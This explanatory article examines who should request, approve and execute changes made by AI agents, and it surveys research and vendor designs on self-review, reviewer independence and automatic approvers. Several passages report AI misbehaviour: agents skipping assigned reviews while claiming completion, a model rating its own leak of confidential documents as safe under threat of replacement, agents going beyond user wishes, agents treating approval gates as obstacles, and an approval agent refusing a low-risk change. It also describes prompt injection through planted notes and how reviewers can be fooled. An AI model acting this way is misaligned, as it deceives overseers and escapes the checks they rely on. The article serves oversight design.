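# Human approval of changes made by AI agents: who may request, who may approve, and what can be approved in advance

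## Who requests, who approves and who carries out a change made by an AI agent?

AI agents are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running commands or proposing code changes. Companies now let them alter live computer systems, for example by merging code or restarting services. IT departments call any such alteration a change. The software company Atlassian's guide *Types of change management for ITSM teams* defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could directly or indirectly affect a service. Organisations usually have rules about who must agree before an engineer makes a change, but those rules were developed for people and don't fit agents well.

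Suppose the disk of a server behind an online shop is filling up. Once it is full, the database can no longer write, and orders will fail. An engineer asks an agent to look into the alert. The agent lists the largest directories, finds several hundred compressed log files, all at least four months old, and concludes that deleting them would free enough space for some weeks. It may well be right, but the company's lawyers may have asked staff to keep those logs, or a colleague may need them to trace a fault from the spring, and nothing on the disk would show this. Without a backup, nobody could recover the logs once they were deleted.

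### The four roles

The requester is the party that proposes a change and asks for permission to make it. Here the requester is the agent, because the engineer asked for a remedy but the agent decided to delete files and chose which ones.

The approver allows or refuses the change. An approver for the log files should know, or find out, whether anyone still needs them. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, the university's guide for its staff, calls the approver the change authority, a person or group chosen according to the type of change and its potential impact.

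The executor carries out the approved change. This takes access to the server but very little judgement, so a short script could do it as well as the agent or the engineer could. The auditor changes nothing, but reads the record afterwards to check that the deleted files were the ones on the approved list and that whoever approved the list had the authority to do so.

Software can keep these roles separate. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway, a server that sits between agents and an application. When an agent asks to write or delete something, the gateway by default stores the request as a draft instead of changing the application's data. A person approves or rejects the draft through a separate administrative interface, and the gateway executes approved drafts. Every decision produces an audit event, including refusals and failures. The paper rates one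 example tool, which permanently deletes a financial transaction, as high-risk and marks it as needing confirmation.

This is a specification with a reference implementation, so it is evidence that engineers can build the separation, but not that many have done so. Zhu and colleagues call the administrative interface the natural place to enforce rules about who may approve what, but each operator still has to write those rules.

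### How one agent comes to fill three of them

There is no such gateway if the engineer starts the agent in her own terminal. The agent then works with her credentials, the keys and tokens that identify her to other systems, which allow it to delete files on the server. The agent is the requester because it chooses deletion as the remedy. It is in effect also the approver, because its settings let it run commands without asking and no one else decides whether to go ahead. It then runs the command, which makes it the executor. The server allows the deletion because it checks only whether the engineer's account has permission to delete those files.

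Nobody chose this arrangement. The administrator who gave the engineer her rights expected an engineer to judge how to use them, and the engineer, who wanted the alert to stop, may never have thought about deletion. She could have deleted the logs herself without asking a colleague, and on many teams she would have, so the roles were already less separate than an auditor might like. But she would at least have looked at the files, whereas an agent with her rights can delete them without anyone looking.

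Borrowed credentials this broad seem to be common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the credentials that agents get today as broadly scoped secrets that an agent, or whoever steals them, can take and use elsewhere. That paper may overstate the problem because it proposes a replacement, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly finds that current agents have only limited privilege management and that fine-grained permission control remains uncommon in practice.

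The auditor is also affected, because the server's log entry holds the engineer's username, a command and a time, and would look the same if she had typed the command herself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls for services to reliably identify the agent, the user on whose behalf it operates, or both. In the disk case the server identifies only the user, which meets that requirement as worded but leaves the auditor unable to tell whether the engineer or the agent ran the command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a fuller record that shows which agent acted, for whom, and with what authorisation. It proposes giving agents their own identifiers, with credentials that have a stated scope and time limit and that the agent cannot pass on.

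### Separation of duties

The agent has bypassed separation of duties, which accountants more often call segregation of duties. Under this rule, no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive action. When a company pays a supplier, for example, a clerk enters the invoice, a manager approves it, and after the payment someone else compares the bank statement with the books. If the clerk could do all of this alone, she could invent a supplier, pay it, and adjust the books to hide the fraud.

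University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties* gives the aim as preventing any employee, or group of employees, from being able both to commit and to conceal an error or fraud. It does this by separating custody of assets from authorising transactions and from recording them. Iowa State University's *Segregation of Duties* is closer to the disk case, stating that no individual should initiate, approve and review the same action. Both documents cover honest mistakes as well as fraud, so the rule applies even when no one is suspected of theft.

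Dividing these duties among different people is a very old practice, although the earliest evidence is thin. *Evolution of Western Internal Control Theory* traces it to the treasury of ancient Egypt. Anderson (1976), in *Discussant's Response to An Auditing Perspective of the Historical Development*, also mentions divided duties among the Pharaoh's scribes, but only in passing and relying on the paper he was discussing. He gives more detail on Rome, where the Senate controlled public revenue and spending, the censors could order payments, and officials called quaestors handled the money. The official who could order a payment therefore did not hold the cash. Most of the early examples concern public funds, but Anderson cautions that this may be because such records survived better than those of merchants.

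*Accounting control* (Mepham, 1986) reprints a much fuller description of the English Exchequer, the Crown's revenue office, written by the judge Geoffrey Gilbert and published in 1738. A man who owed the Crown money paid it to a teller, who wrote the sum on a parchment bill and threw the bill down a pipe into the Tally Court. There a cutter notched the same sum into a stick, the tally. Officials compared the tally with a written entry and split the stick in two. The payer took one part and the chamberlains kept the other. A separate office reckoned what the man owed because, Gilbert explained, someone who settled his account where he paid might collude with the officials there. The teller also sat apart from the Tally Court, since the tally fixed the sum for which he had to answer. Mepham traces the word "control" to this kind of bookkeeping, as a contraction of "counter roll", a duplicate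 record used to validate the first.

Accountants kept the rule when bookkeeping moved onto computers. Oregon's state accounting manual separates the analysts who design a system from the programmers who write and test its programs, and both from the operators who run it. It also describes the IT department as a support function that neither initiates nor authorises transactions. On that view, the whole department only carries out what others request and approve, unlike an AI agent that investigates a full disk and chooses the remedy.

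Computer scientists took up separation of duty in the 1980s. A paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney compared military with commercial data security and described separation of duty as one of two main safeguards against fraud and error. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records the proceedings of a workshop held in October 1987 to respond to the paper. GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, which government auditors use to examine federal computer systems, first appeared in January 1999, according to its 2009 edition. The 2024 edition treats segregation of duties as a separate category of controls, alongside configuration management.

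The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, probably made the rule part of software teams' daily routine, at least in American companies. A programmer who can alter a billing program unobserved can alter the accounts, so financial auditors began checking changes to programs. *Seven Strategies for Compliance Change Management*, a 2007 article in the trade publication ESJ, called the Act perhaps the biggest regulatory driver of change management and named a clear separation of duties as the one thing that companies with effective practices had in common.

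In the manual process that Wolters Kluwer (2024) describes, a developer takes code out of the repository, changes it and puts it back, and then a second person, the change manager, logs on and moves it to the live system. Automated tools now do much of that second step, and the separation depends largely on the settings of the code repository, which can require a review before a proposed change goes in. *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, from ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, therefore tells auditors to examine those review requirements and find out which users can modify them.

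### Approval gates, permissions and notifications

An approval gate is a point at which an action cannot proceed until someone with authority allows it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run computing jobs. The platform uses the simplest form of gate, in which the agent shows the user the action it proposes and waits for a yes or a no. In the disk case, the engineer would see the list of files and the command, and no logs would be deleted until she approved.

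A permission determines what an identity can do, and a computer can check it without consulting anyone. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a permission as a unit of policy that represents a specific allowed operation, and an approval as an explicit confirmation from a user or designated reviewer. It distinguishes both from a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. The availability of a tool shows only what an agent can invoke.

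The disk case involves all of these. The agent has a command line, and its account has permission to delete. It is less clear whether the grant covers deletion, because "look into the alert" may or may not include removing anything. An approval would settle that doubt, but a wider permission would not.

The agent also cannot treat a document it finds on the disk as approval. Zhou and Zhang argue that a retrieved document may supply facts for a decision but does not gain the authority to approve anything merely because the agent has read it. For example, the log directory might contain a note that the files are safe to delete after thirty days, but someone may have written it years ago, for a different server, or put it there to mislead.

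A notification tells a person about a change without requiring their approval. A chat message announcing that the agent is deleting old logs lets the engineer object if she reads it in time, but otherwise the deletion goes ahead. An approval gate would block the deletion until someone approved it. A busy channel of notifications can look like oversight even though the changes go ahead when nobody answers.

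Approval requests take up people's attention, so designers do not require approval for every action. In the default setting of *PegasusAI Studio*, agents may read logs, inspect events and edit files inside the user's own project directories without a prompt. Writes anywhere else in the home directory always need the user's confirmation, as does every submission of a computing job. The developers restricted writes to the home directory because an unprompted write to the agent's own configuration could change the settings that determine when it must ask for confirmation.

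### Three types of change, and two questions

IT departments already vary the amount of approval with the kind of change. ServiceNow's *Change types*, documentation for a widely used change-management product, follows ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services, in recognising three:

- A standard change is a low-risk, repeatable change with a documented procedure, which the organisation has authorised in advance as a type.
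- A normal change is one that the organisation assesses and authorises individually before anyone makes it.
- An emergency change is an urgent one that goes through a shortened approval process.

Clearing the disk could fall under any of these. It is an emergency change if the shop will stop taking orders within minutes. If there is a week left and no agreed procedure, it is a normal change, and someone should ask the lawyers about the logs. If the agent had proposed adding storage instead, the change might already have been approved, since Atlassian gives that as an example of a standard change.

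How much freedom the agent has depends on who may approve its changes and what each approval covers. The rules may let the engineer who set the agent to work approve its changes herself, let a second agent approve them, or require approval from another person. An approval may cover a single action, such as deleting specific files from one server today, or a defined type of action, such as deleting compressed logs beyond a certain age from a named directory. In the second case, a person decides once and the agent may act on that decision many times.

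## Why should an agent not approve its own change?

The engineer with the full disk could set up her agent to ask itself, before deleting anything, whether the deletion is safe, and to go ahead if it answers yes. The record would then show a request and an approval, both from the same agent. There are four arguments against counting that answer as an approval: the agent may repeat the mistake behind its proposal, text that misled it once may mislead it again, it has a task to finish, and nobody can hold it to account. Researchers have tested parts of the first three, mostly by having language models, the text-trained systems that drive these agents, grade answers or code. Very little of this work covers approval of changes to live systems.

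### Shared error

The agent proposed deleting the old compressed logs because it assumed they were disposable. It will probably assume the same when it reviews the proposal, because the list of files doesn't show that the lawyers want them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as the central difficulty in checking agents' work: the checker often has the same information as the worker. It cites an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into agents' tools. The agents reported the fault 91% of the time when a tool returned an explicit error message, but only 59% of the time when it returned a believable wrong number.

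A reviewer who shares the agent's mistakes can miss many more wrong changes than an independent reviewer would. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent proposes 1,000 changes and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong changes lets 10 through, or 1% of all changes. If the reviewer instead shares the agent's mistake in three quarters of the wrong changes and catches none of those, 37.5 get through on average. The reviewer still catches 80% of the other 12.5 but misses 2.5, so 40 wrong changes go ahead in total, or 4% of all changes.

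More generally, let *e* be the proportion of proposals that are wrong, *s* the proportion of those in which the reviewer shares the mistake, and *c* the proportion of the rest that the reviewer catches. The proportion of all proposals that are wrong and get through is *e* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)). With the numbers above, even a reviewer who caught every mistake they did not share would let through wrong changes in 3.75% of all proposals. More careful review would therefore help little unless the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't.

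The three-quarters figure is made up, but language models do share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did the more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three well-known models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

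These studies compare different models, and a model presumably shares even more mistakes with itself. But none of them gives a value for *s*. Kim and colleagues' 60%, for example, covers only questions that both models got wrong. A model may also recognise on review a mistake it made when answering.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) comes closer to testing self-review. Tsui collected mistakes in mathematics and factual answers that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%, so they missed most of these mistakes whoever seemed to have made them. However, the models had already missed them once, so the mistakes were probably harder to catch than average.

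An agent can also carry a mistake into its own tests. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a program to check other agents' work. The program rejected a permitted read-only query because the agent had left the necessary tool off a list. The agent's tests left out the same query, so they did not expose the fault. This mistake would have blocked legitimate work, but an agent that overlooked a danger could also leave it out of its tests.

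### Shared input

Suppose the log directory contains a misleading note that the files are safe to delete, and the agent proposes deleting them because of it. If the agent consults the same note when it reviews the proposal, the proposal will look well supported. An attacker who can write to a log or a support ticket could then obtain both the request and the approval by planting a single text. Security researchers call this kind of planted instruction a prompt injection.

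*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are more likely to approve unsafe code when it appears as their own earlier output. The researchers used SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and planted comments in the source files that looked like notes from the maintainers. The comments encouraged unsafe practices, such as database queries that an attacker could manipulate. The researchers kept only the cases in which a model had followed the planted comment, then asked the model whether to approve the patch. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve the patch when it appeared as the model's own earlier output than when it appeared in a new conversation.

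This experiment is the closest of these to an approval decision, although no patch went into a live system. It does not show that the planted text itself swayed the approval, because the researchers varied how the patch appeared to the model, and a model may rate its own output more favourably whether or not anyone has planted text.

Even without an attacker, an outdated document can mislead an agent. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) imagine a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under an old risk policy, retrieved from a company document store that also holds the current one. If the agent checked its decision against the same old policy, it would find nothing wrong.

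A human engineer who trusted the note would also approve the deletion, so a second reader helps only if she consults something else, such as the lawyers. Cleaning up what the agent reads would not be enough either. Jing (2026) points out in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* that an agent with a legitimate goal and trustworthy inputs may still try to delete a protected file.

### Task pressure

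The engineer told the agent to deal with the alert. If the agent rejects its own proposal, the alert stays on and the agent has to find another remedy. Developers train agents to complete tasks, so agents might lean towards approving any change that lets them finish, much as a clerk might lean towards approving invoices if his bonus depended on how many were paid.

There is little direct evidence for this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Either a pull towards finishing or unreliability would explain these results.

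In one test by Khullar and colleagues, an AI assistant handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the same disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. The threat was present throughout, so the test does not measure how much of the difference, if any, came from the threat.

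The rest of their study points to a different cause. They compared ten models' ratings of the same action in a new conversation, where a user presents it, and in the conversation where the model produced it. They call the tendency to rate it more favourably in the original conversation self-attribution bias. When models rated code patches in a new conversation, a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one that failed. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Most of the increase in ratings was for patches that failed. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

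This looks more like commitment to an earlier answer than pressure to finish a task. If so, there is a simple remedy. Khullar and colleagues recommend putting the action and its history into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. But they tested only short, simple exchanges, and an agent investigating a server may take hundreds of steps.

Another experiment casts some doubt on the remedy. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The model then reviewed each piece, either in a session with the full history or in a fresh one with only the finished piece. It found only about 28% of the errors with the history and 27% without. Song first claimed a clear advantage for the fresh session but withdrew the claim in a revised version, partly because the records of one run could not be verified.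 A fresh session did do better than a second review in the same session. The history may have made little difference because the errors were Song's and not the model's own. Khullar and colleagues found the bias much weaker for work that the model had not produced.

Tsui found a much larger gap by a different method. The main experiment placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the correct result. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, success was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error when prompted. An approval step would also prompt them, by explicitly asking for a review, so the gap there is probably smaller.

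### Do models favour their own work?

A preference for its own work would be a more obvious reason not to let a model approve its own change. Several early studies reported such a preference, but a model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier experiments with a control for this. Where the judging model's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with a similarly poor one from another model. A judge that favoured itself should vote for its own bad answer more often than for the substitute.

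Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some preference remained, especially in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average of 65.4% of its vote, and 23.3 percentage points of that remained after the control.

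This is good evidence that favouritism is not the main problem, but it is not very reassuring about self-approval. The judges often voted for bad answers because they could not tell that the answers were bad, whoever had written them. An agent that reviews its own mistaken change may also be unable to see the mistake.

Newer models give a similar result. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, so that a judge could not recognise its own work by its writing style. The models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded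 two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when told it was their own, whether or not that was true, than when told it came from another language model. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling a model it had written a patch had little effect. The two findings may be closer than they look, since the differences Khullar and colleagues treated as small were as large as half a point on a ten-point scale.

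Whether AI models favour their own work is still an open question. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents scored 117 research papers written by agents, and differences in strictness between the reviewers outweighed any tendency to favour their own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), however, finds pronounced self-preference in several leading models. All of this evidence concerns the grading of text, answers or ideas. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), another study of self-preference, lists agent tasks among the areas researchers have yet to investigate.

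On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a developer or agent submits a proposed change as a pull request, which waits for review before it joins the main code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 208,145 pull requests that the same AI product had both written and reviewed. GitHub's Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Two of the other three products also commented more on their own work, and OpenAI's Codex showed almost no difference. This is some evidence that the products do not approve their own work without scrutiny. However, the pull requests differed in size and kind, and one product may run several models. Nobody checked whether the comments were correct, and a reviewer can leave many comments but still miss the most important fault.

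### Accountability

An auditor can also use an approval to find out whom to ask. If the lawyers discover that the logs are gone, a named engineer can explain what she knew when she approved the deletion, and the company can train her, discipline her or withdraw her authority. An agent can produce an explanation on request, but it cannot bear consequences. This would remain a reason for human approval even if agents reviewed changes as well as people do.

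Sulpovar and colleagues apply a separation-of-duties rule to authorising the documents that agents use. Their document store also records who authorised each version. In their example, an auditor questions an agent's purchasing decision six months later, and no record shows which version of the policy the agent used. Their store would provide that record. It covers only the documents behind a decision, and they leave authorisation of the action itself to future work.

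In practice, the responsible person is often hard to find. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. When they are reviewed, other automated agents do a substantial part of the work, and people often steer the coding agent instead of independently reviewing its code. The record may then name a person, but that person helped to make the change.

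When an agent approves its own changes, the engineer who switched it on can answer only for letting it do so. She made no decision about these particular logs and may not have known that they existed. One could argue that this is enough, because the company answers for its agents anyway and an auditor can always find the engineer. That is a question about responsibility, and experiments on models cannot settle it. Having a named human approver doesn't guarantee much by itself either, because a person who approves without looking can explain little afterwards.

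### Self-checks and self-approval

Some evidence supports having agents check their own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks, with the same kind of access as the agent in the disk case. The agents tried to check their work in 99.5% of cases, and when a check reported an error, it was right 92.65% of the time on average. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also found that agents improved their research ideas and experiments by reviewing and revising them. Song's fresh-session review is also easy to add, because it needs only one extra session and no new infrastructure.

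*VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can find mistakes in its own work without any change to the model. Several attempts at the same task may produce conflicting answers, and the model can then check the points where they differ. It can also check one claim at a time, consult a source that the earlier attempts left out, and follow checks that people have written. In the disk case, the agent might find what it missed the first time by searching the company's records for instructions about keeping logs.

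This is a good reason to have agents check their work, but a check may stop a change, while an approval releases one. The engineer should take seriously any problem the agent reports, since such reports are usually right. She learns much less when the agent reports none. In the command-line tests, many wrong solutions passed the agents' checks, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they did detect.

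In the earlier example, the agent's own review, which shares three quarters of its mistakes, stops 10 of the 50 wrong changes. If that review counts as approval, the other 40 go ahead. If those 40 go instead to an independent reviewer who catches 80% of them, 8 get through. Had the agent not checked at all, the reviewer would have seen all 50 and let 10 through. This small gain disappears if the agent's clean report makes the reviewer slightly less careful, so that she catches 75% of the 40 and again lets 10 through.

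False alarms matter less when a check can only stop a change. If the agent wrongly objects to the deletion, the engineer loses some time looking into it, whereas a wrong approval could permanently destroy the logs. A false alarm does more harm when the shop is minutes from losing orders, which is one reason for having a separate procedure for emergencies.

Some companies already use self-checks in this limited way. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a tool that runs inside a developer's coding agent and comments on a change before anyone else sees it. In an interactive session, the developer records a decision on each comment before the change goes to human review.

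The person who approves a change also needs to know what the agent checked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that an agent's report state what was checked and where, separately from how confident the agent is. In the full-disk case, the agent would tell the engineer that no running program had the log files open, and that it had not found out whether the lawyers still needed them.

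## Can the person who asked, or a second agent, be the approver?

Suppose the engineer wants to stop the disk from filling up again. She asks Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to change the server's clean-up script so that it deletes compressed logs after four months. Copilot writes the code, opens a pull request and asks her to review it. Her review isn't fully independent, because she chose the task even though she didn't write the code. If she doesn't know that the lawyers want the logs, she will see nothing wrong with deleting them.

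### The person who asked

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that when someone asks Copilot to create a pull request, their own approval does not count towards the number the repository requires, and another reviewer has to approve the pull request before it can be merged. In May 2026 GitHub clarified the wording to say that the person who asked may approve the pull request, but someone else must also approve it. Earlier, in July 2025, when the agent was still in preview, GitHub did not let anyone who had started the work by assigning an issue to Copilot approve the resulting pull request at all.

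The rule treats the engineer and the agent together as the requester. Without it, she could avoid her team's review requirement by having Copilot write her code and then approving it herself, and the script would go live without a colleague seeing it. But the rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals.

That is awkward for an engineer who works alone. If she requires one approval, nobody can give it, and Copilot's pull requests stay open. If she removes the requirement, the pull requests can be merged without approval.

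Some tools use a weaker rule that avoids this problem. *Out-of-band approval* (Kwak, 2026) describes Alpacon, a product that controls access to servers. Alpacon separates the channels used for requests and approvals, but not the people. An agent's command line or access token can submit a request but can never approve one. Approvals must come through the web console or Slack, each of which has its own check that a live person is responding. The engineer may therefore request a deletion from her command line and approve it herself in Slack.

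Alpacon identifies the channel from the type of credential and does not try to detect whether a person or an agent is acting, because an agent could imitate a person. This stops an agent, or a thief who has stolen its token, from approving the agent's requests. It does not stop the engineer from approving her own mistake or deliberately deleting evidence. Kwak also acknowledges that the rule fails if the engineer lets the agent use a browser in which she is logged in.

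Kwak works for the company that sells Alpacon, which had not yet built an option to require two different people, so he has a reason to present channel separation as sufficient. Channel separation is a sensible minimum for someone working alone, because that person at least has to look at the request before the agent goes ahead. When a colleague is available, GitHub's rule protects against more, but it takes some of that colleague's time.

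GitHub seems to accept the requester's approval for a narrower decision, whether to run a repository's workflows on Copilot's code. Workflows are scripts that GitHub runs automatically to test new code, and some have access to passwords and other secrets. When Copilot opens a pull request, the workflows wait until a person presses a button. GitHub gives the instructions for this to the person whose review Copilot has requested, so she can apparently press it herself. Administrators can remove this requirement to get test results sooner, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. GitHub warns that unreviewed code from Copilot may then gain write access to the repository.

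### Copilot as a reviewer

GitHub also offers Copilot code review, which comments on pull requests. By default, its reviews do not count as approvals. On 20 July 2026, GitHub began requesting these reviews automatically in repositories where Code Quality, another GitHub product, was enabled. Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and GitHub (2026) reversed the decision on 7 August.

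On 27 August GitHub extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's coding agent. Automatic reviews of that agent's pull requests had been limited, but could now be as thorough as any other. GitHub also removed a size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines. Copilot could now review code written by its own coding agent without anyone requesting it, but a person still had to give any required approval.

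That changed on 1 September, when GitHub released a public preview in which Copilot's approval can count towards the requirement. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, Copilot now assesses in every review whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this doesn't affect merging unless administrators turn on approvals, which are off by default. An enterprise or one of its organisations can forbid these approvals everywhere, and a repository's administrators can limit them to certain file paths. If anyone adds commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's.

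GitHub does not say whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot wrote, either in the announcement or in its code review instructions as of 21 September. The rule for requesters calls for "another reviewer", which could include Copilot, since it appears in the list of reviewers alongside people. The older wording, "someone else", sounds more like a person, but GitHub wrote it before Copilot could approve anything.

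If Copilot's approval does count, GitHub would disregard the engineer's approval of the clean-up script but accept one from the product that wrote it. A one-person team could then meet the requirement alone. A larger team can avoid the problem by requiring two approvals, because the engineer's does not count and Copilot can presumably give only one.

The position is no clearer at Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool. In July 2026, a user reported in *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs* that Cursor's approval agent had declined to approve a low-risk pull request from Cursor's own coding agent. The approval agent said the reason was that a comment from an automated bug checker was missing. The user could not tell whether Cursor intended the refusal.

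GitHub has since changed how Copilot reviews code. A GitHub post of 30 November 2026, reprinted in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, describes three levels of review but does not mention who may approve. In tests on real pull requests, the cheapest level found 57% of the real problems and the most thorough found 67%, at a median cost of $7.90 per review. GitHub estimated these figures by comparing Copilot's findings with problems that people or other agents had identified, which leaves out problems that everyone missed, so the true figures are probably lower. The tests measured comments, not approvals, but a reviewer that misses a third of the known problems will probably approve some pull requests that it should not.

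### What makes a second agent independent?

A second agent has its own name in the record, but it adds little as an approver if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as the earlier calculation of shared error showed. Its independence depends on its model, what it reads, who writes its instructions and whether the requesting agent can influence it.

GitHub's post gives an argument for using several reviewers. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding a bug, the chance that at least one of two finds it is 1 − 0.4², or 84%, and with three it is about 94%. This calculation holds only if the reviewers miss bugs independently. GitHub acknowledges that some bugs remain hard for a given model however often it looks, and recommends combining models with different weaknesses. In its own benchmark, at $3 per pull request, a combination of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found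 66.2% of critical bugs. The better of the two models, run repeatedly for the same money, found 61.3%. Using a different model as a second reviewer helped, but the combination still missed about a third of the critical bugs.

The benefit also depends on how the reviewers' findings are combined. GitHub's cheapest level runs four copies of one model and discards any finding that too few of them report. That reduces false alarms, but in GitHub's worked example a strict voting threshold also discards a finding about a real bug. Discarding lone findings defeats much of the purpose of adding a different model. For an approval, it would be safer to let one serious objection stop the change until a person has looked at it.

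The reviewer's inputs matter as much as its model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer for the commands of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain planted instructions. If the agent had decided to delete the logs because of a misleading note in the log directory, the reviewer would see only the engineer's request and the delete command.

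Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer other combinations of information. The reviewer did worse when it also saw the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Even with the note hidden, though, the reviewer would not know about the lawyers, so it would also need something like a list of records that the company must keep.

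It can be hard to keep a reviewing agent's instructions separate from the agent whose work it reviews. GitHub lets teams write instructions for Copilot's reviews in repository files, and Copilot reads the version in the branch under review. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but an agent writing a pull request could also change the instructions for the review of its own work, for example by adding a line that deleting old logs needs no comment. Reading the instructions from the main branch would prevent this. Otherwise, administrators can exclude the instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve.

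The requesting agent also should not start or brief the reviewer. Anthropic explains that when Claude Code hands part of a task to another agent, Claude Code's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task at the handover, while it is still recognisable as the agent's own choice. If the agent in the disk case started its own reviewer and told it that the engineer wanted the logs deleted, the reviewer would have no reason to doubt it.

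Claude Code's reviewer gives the agent a reason each time it refuses a command. The reason helps the agent find a safer method, but it could also help the agent find a version of the same command that passes. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

The department that keeps Google's services running requires this kind of separation. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write that the agent that writes source code must be strictly isolated from the agent that defines its tests or reviews it. They argue that the first agent's biases could otherwise pass to the second, and that untested requirements would be assumed to hold. The rule would address the case where an agent left the same permitted query out of both its program and its tests. But the paper does not specify whether the two agents must use different models, and it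 gives no measurements of the rule's effect.

### Automatic reviewers for permission requests

Coding agents also ask permission for much smaller steps than merging code, such as running a single command. OpenAI's agent Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and asks before going outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this mode changes only the reviewer and leaves the sandbox and its limits the same.

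OpenAI's reason for separating the roles is similar to the earlier argument about task pressure. Claw Times quotes the company as saying that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". With the separate reviewer, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. The reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it sees, but that figure does not measure how many approvals were mistakes.

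Anthropic has published error rates for the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode. Claude can read files and edit those within the project without the reviewer's approval, but the reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands. In the tests Anthropic first reported, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

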